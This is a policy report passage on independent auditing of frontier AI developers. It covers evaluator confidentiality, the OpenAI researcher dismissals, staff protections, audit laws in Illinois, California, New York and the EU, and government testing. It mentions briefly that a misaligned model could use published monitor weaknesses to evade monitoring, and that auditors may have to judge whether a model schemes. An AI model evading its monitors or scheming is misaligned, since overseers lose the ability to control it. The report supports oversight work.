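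This sorting won't settle every case. A detailed description of a monitor's weaknesses would help other companies fix their own monitors, but could also help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the one described. The company can reasonably hold back such details until it has fixed the weaknesses. Some discoveries, such as a better way to find faults in a training run, help with both safety and speed.

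The evaluators' own confidentiality rules also restrict who can check their work. In February, METR (2026) described how it sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR. Only the researchers directly involved know an unreleased model's abilities, which company made it and when it is evaluated, and they refer to it by a code name. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from spotting errors in the analysis before publication. METR could partly make up for this by giving one experienced colleague full access only to look for mistakes.

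### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three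 researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared or with whom, so the link to METR rests on Korbak's account.

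Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or honest cooperation with an investigation. It could be both, since an employee might break a company rule by giving investigators something they needed, especially if nobody had written down what the investigators were allowed to receive.

The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. Regardless of who is right, employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid evaluators altogether.

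A modest drop in employees' willingness to speak can keep a problem hidden. Suppose 20 employees know about a fault, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, that chance falls to 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). But employees influence one another, so a well-known dismissal could silence most of them at once.

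### What protects evaluators and staff

OpenAI signed its agreement with Apollo Research about five weeks after the dispute became public. The list of pre-approved employees gives those on it some protection, because OpenAI has agreed that they may talk. It does much less for an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something wrong. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking to that employee in any depth, which removes the privacy a nervous employee would want most.

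A few terms would protect staff better. The company could state in writing that answering an evaluator's questions in good faith does not break its confidentiality rules, as long as the evaluator is bound to keep the answers secret. It could let any employee contact the evaluator without telling a manager. Before disciplining anyone over such a conversation, it could be required to justify the decision to someone outside the management chain, such as an independent board member. The company could still punish leaks to competitors or the press.

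Evaluators can also help by keeping few records of who told them what. METR restricts the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, a rule that could protect an employee's identity as well as a company's secrets.

A company can't fire outside evaluators, but it can retaliate by refusing their requests, reducing their computing power or declining to renew the agreement. Anthropic gave METR more access in the November assessment than METR had expected, but could still turn down individual requests. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate, but its conditions are in an open letter and aren't enforceable.

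The right to publish gives an evaluator some protection, because a company that cuts off access after a harsh report will have to answer questions about it. This works only if people can see what happened. The company and the evaluator should therefore publish how long the placement lasts and how either side can end it, and their agreement should let the evaluator announce any reduction in access. Similarly, Apollo Research has the right to report a refused attestation, so OpenAI can't withhold the information secretly.

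### Questions to ask about a published audit

A reader who can't see the confidential evidence can still learn a lot from how an evaluator describes the terms of its work. These questions apply to any published audit, and the evaluator should be able to answer all of them without revealing confidential information.

1. **Could the company have stopped the report?** If so, the reader should ask how many other reviews it commissioned and whether they all appeared.
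2. **Which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see?** A general statement that the report contains redactions isn't enough. The evaluator should go through its main conclusions one by one.
3. **Why did the company remove that evidence, and does the evaluator agree with the reason?** An evaluator that passes on the company's reason without comment may not have been asked for an opinion, or may disagree.
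4. **Does the company's public account match what it told the evaluator in private?** The reader should look especially at numbers close to a threshold and at words such as "not yet".
5. **Which facts come only from the company's word?** These include attestations, answers to questionnaires and test scores that the evaluator did not reproduce.
6. **What did the evaluator ask for and not receive?** A long list of refusals in one area may be more revealing than the findings in another.
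7. **Who could speak to the evaluator, and did the company know who they were?** If managers chose every employee the evaluator met, the absence of complaints means little.
8. **Did the evaluators disagree among themselves?** If they did, the reader needs the range of their views as well as the majority's.
9. **Which models and dates does the report cover?** A sound conclusion about July's models may not apply to the ones the company was using when the report came out.
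10. **What could the company do to the evaluator after an unfavourable report?** If it could end the work the next day, a favourable report deserves less trust than the same report from an evaluator with guaranteed access and its own money.

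## Making the audit count: law, standards and who checks the auditors

Under most of the agreements made in 2026, an AI company does not have to act on an evaluator's findings. If an evaluator working inside the company finds that some of its agents run without any monitoring, and publishes this, the company can close the gap, dispute the finding or ignore it, and still release its next model on schedule. Anthropic changed its reports voluntarily after METR's reviews.

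An audit finding has more effect if its consequences are set in advance. The mildest consequence is a duty to respond. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large online platform whose audit is less than fully positive has one month to set out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, likens those audits to the ones Illinois will soon require of AI companies.

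Under stronger arrangements, the report goes to a regulator, or the company must pay a fine or hold back a model until it fixes the fault. A contract can require the company to reply, and even to delay a release, but only a law can impose these measures on a company that doesn't agree to them.

### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Amodei likened embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. American regulators keep teams of examiners more or less permanently at the largest banks. The table compares the examiners' position with that of METR's team at Anthropic.

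| Question | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | A government regulator | Anthropic chose METR |
| Who can remove them? | The regulator, but not the bank | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| What can they compel? | Access to the bank's records, and testimony under oath | Nothing; their access depends on Anthropic's agreement |
| What can follow a bad finding? | Orders to change, fines and the removal of managers; prosecutors can bring criminal charges | Publication, and whatever Anthropic decides to do |
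| What does the public see? | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | METR's conclusions, but not any evidence that Anthropic redacts |

The comparison fits the daily work well. Resident examiners see decisions as managers make them and can check a month later whether a promised fix was made. Anthropic likewise expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training and follow release decisions. Both groups may also come to sympathise with the people they watch.

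METR is freer to publish its findings than a bank examiner. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Bank regulators keep their findings secret partly because a public warning could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. An AI company has no depositors, so that reason for secrecy doesn't apply. But publicity is also METR's only way to put pressure on Anthropic, and it works only while Anthropic cares what customers, investors and politicians think.

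The comparison between METR and bank examiners fails because METR lacks their legal power. Gyges objects that bank regulators work for the government and can send bankers to prison, while METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Examiners can't imprison anyone themselves, since that takes a prosecutor and a court, but a banker who obstructs an examination commits a crime. No comparable law covers an employee who misleads METR. The difference in funding is smaller than it looks, because banks also pay for their own supervision, though they can't choose the supervisor or withhold the fee.

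Amodei's essay cited banks as a precedent for placing supervisors among employees. He did not claim that METR would have a regulator's powers, though a reader could easily get that impression.

Gyges also points out that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract could run for two years, let an arbitrator settle disputes about access, and require the company to pay the remaining fee to a neutral fund if it ended the work early. It would still be weaker than a law, because the company could refuse to renew it.

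Legal powers also achieve little if nobody uses them in time. US Federal Reserve examiners had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings and concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. An audit agreement should therefore set a deadline for fixing each serious finding and name the person who must act if the company misses it.

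### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after a company first meets the criteria, whichever is later.

A company meets the criteria if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the law reaches any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Because the threshold measures computing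 power rather than danger, a company that trained an equally capable model with less computing could fall outside the law.

The company chooses its auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This ban covers only the auditor and the company under audit, so if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, the rule would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire but wouldn't stop OpenAI. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers may argue about whether it includes a joint investment programme like Anthropic's with Accenture.

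Friendships and job talks don't disqualify an auditor, but the report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. That wording is broad enough to cover the job talks that AEF-1's checklist missed.

The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the Act. The company may protect its secrets by requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. In a signed report, the auditor then assesses whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends how to fix them, evaluates the company's internal controls in detail, and describes the methods used.

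The audit tests compliance with one section of the Act, which mainly requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's models are safe. The company sets its own danger thresholds in the framework. A company that follows lax thresholds could therefore receive a clean report, while a more ambitious company that misses one of its own targets receives a worse one.

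The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the Act permits redactions even then. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to hold some, but the audit provisions don't give officials a right to them.

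An unfavorable audit carries no penalty in itself. But a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so an auditor who reports a serious deviation may help the attorney general build a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to a company that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first one might pay no more in fines than it saved in fees. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

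The Act also doesn't protect employees who report concerns to the outside auditor. It protects staff responsible for the most serious risks only when they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company. An employee who believed, as Tomek Korbak did, that a company had dismissed them over what they told an evaluator would have to look for protection outside the Act. Legislators could fix this before 2028 by adding a few words.

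### California, New York, the EU and the White House Accord

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Both rely on disclosure. Large developers publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and according to DLA Piper (2026) they also send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. The frameworks must describe how a company uses outside assessors, but a company that hardly used any could comply by saying so.

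| Rule | Outside check | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None required; companies disclose how they use outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | None required; companies disclose how they use outside assessors | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
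| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent testing of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The code is voluntary, but breaches of the AI Act behind it can cost 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

The state laws differ in who can enforce them. In Illinois and New York, people harmed by a violation can't sue under the state's law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California also leaves civil penalties to its attorney general but lets covered employees sue over retaliation themselves. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Whistleblower protections matter to auditors because employees often know where a company's records are incomplete.

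The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to the work of METR and Apollo Research, because it has outsiders test models rather than only check compliance. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose a "systemic risk", signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. They also agree that, after release, they will give suitable outside evaluators free access and won't retaliate against them for testing and publishing in good faith.

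A signatory can skip the independent tests if its model is similar to one that has already been shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because few evaluators are available, companies could use the second exception often, so the EU should ask how hard they searched.

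The AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no American state has under these laws. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand access to it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The fines are also much larger. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the widest backing from the companies and the least legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed the two-page document on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk. It sets out four layers of control:

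1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

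The fourth layer addresses a gap in the Illinois law, which doesn't require anyone in particular to act on the auditor's recommendations. The third layer is less clear. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' job as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is much harder to assess than whether the company's controls work, and an auditor could be able to assess one but not the other.

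The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms the same way. The accord doesn't define an adequate audit, so nobody can say whether OpenAI's November placements meet its terms. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law.

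### Accreditation, safe harbours and a regulator for auditors

An accreditation body would examine evaluators and certify those that are competent and independent. In Illinois, this would help define "demonstrated competence", which a company will otherwise interpret for itself when it hires an auditor. But deciding what to examine is difficult. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Any standard written now would probably describe the methods of the few existing organisations, which go out of date within months as models outgrow the tests. It could also keep out newcomers who might notice different problems.

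Narrower licences, each covering one area such as cybersecurity or loss of control, would reduce these difficulties. Evaluators could renew them every two years by finding faults that examiners had planted in a model or a set of records. This would test skill directly, but a skilled evaluator could still be lenient with a client.

A safe harbour is a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. In this field, the term covers at least three proposals with quite different effects.

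The least controversial proposal is a safe harbour for evaluators. Someone who tests a model's safeguards may have to break the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. A safe harbour would protect them from both if they tested in good faith and reported dangerous flaws responsibly. The EU code's ban on retaliation is a version of this protection. Companies object that attackers could pose as researchers, which is a good reason to require registration for the most dangerous tests.

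Another proposal, in an early version of California's SB 813, would have given developers certified by approved private bodies some protection in lawsuits over harm. Companies would then want audits even where no law required them, but the protection could also weaken their incentive to take precautions. Suppose a company can spend $20 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. If it would have to pay for all the damage, the precaution saves it $30 million on average, which is more than the precaution costs. If passing an audit halves what the company would owe, the precaution saves it only $15 million, and a company that looked only at its legal costs would skip it. Companies would also look for the most lenient certifier, much as Gujarat's factories valued lenient auditors.

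The third proposal would keep audit documents out of court, so that a company wouldn't fear giving its opponents a candid list of its faults. The Illinois law offers a little of this protection by exempting auditors' working papers held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copies. Full protection would encourage frankness, but people the company had harmed might need those documents to prove that it knew about the danger. A compromise would protect the auditor's notes and opinions, but not the company's underlying records.

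None of these measures checks whether an accredited auditor does good work. In accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. The US Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges must register with the PCAOB, which sets auditing standards, inspects some of each firm's audits, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board.

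An equivalent for AI could reopen a sample of audits and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but the sample would have to be large. If eight companies each had one audit a year and inspectors chose a fifth at random, they would check one or two. An auditor with a single client would have a 67% chance of at least one inspection in five years (1 − 0.8⁵), but by then most of the models it had cleared would be obsolete. It would make more sense to inspect all eight audits in less depth.

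AI auditing has no agreed standard for an inspector to judge auditors against. This is less of a problem for procedural work, because an inspector can establish whether an auditor read the logs it cited even if the science is unsettled. For questions like whether a model is scheming, the inspector could at least check that the auditor disclosed its assumptions and any evidence against its conclusions.

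Finding inspectors would be harder. They would need the same rare skills as the auditors, and many would have worked with them or hope to work for them. Even accounting, a far larger profession, has had trouble with this. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly for using confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, which it got with help from former PCAOB employees it had hired. A regulator for AI auditors would need a waiting period before its staff could join the firms they inspect. Its staff, like the auditors, should also read most of the evidence on the AI companies' premises.

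### Government evaluators

Governments could also do more of the evaluation themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test frontier models. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. In May 2026 the US government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

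Government evaluators don't face the commercial pressures that private ones do, but they answer to politicians, who may have interests of their own. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. Nothing suggests that this has influenced CAISI's tests, but critics would rightly want to know if a private evaluator had received that much from someone it was assessing. CAISI also tracks international competition in AI, and a government that wants its own companies to win may not welcome a finding that slows them down.

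Both institutes have less power than their official status suggests, because they have relied on voluntary agreements that a company can refuse, much as it can refuse METR. A 2026 American executive order may lead to more regular access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider planning for up to 30 days of government access before release. Thirty days would be ten times as long as Apollo Research had with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Of the bodies discussed here, only the European Commission can legally compel a company to provide access to its model.

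Secrecy helps government evaluators with some work but makes them harder to trust. They can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor should have. But Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and would share it only with a select group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from smaller AI companies about the arrangement. Outsiders can criticise METR's methods because METR publishes them, but with a secret framework, nobody outside the group can tell whether a model passed a hard or an easy test. Government testing doesn't have to be this secret, since the British institute has published more about its methods.

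As for capacity, 40 evaluations is a large number for this field, but it doesn't show how thorough they were. Governments can draw experts from their weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, but they struggle to match AI companies' pay. They have also mostly evaluated models rather than companies. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon won't reveal whether its developer ignores its own safety policy, so governments would need new staff and new legal powers before they could replace private auditors.

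Government institutes could take on a smaller job much sooner. Illinois officials will receive audit reports that the companies have already redacted. An institute with security-cleared staff could read the unredacted versions and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusions. It would need a legal right to see the full reports, because a company could otherwise refuse.
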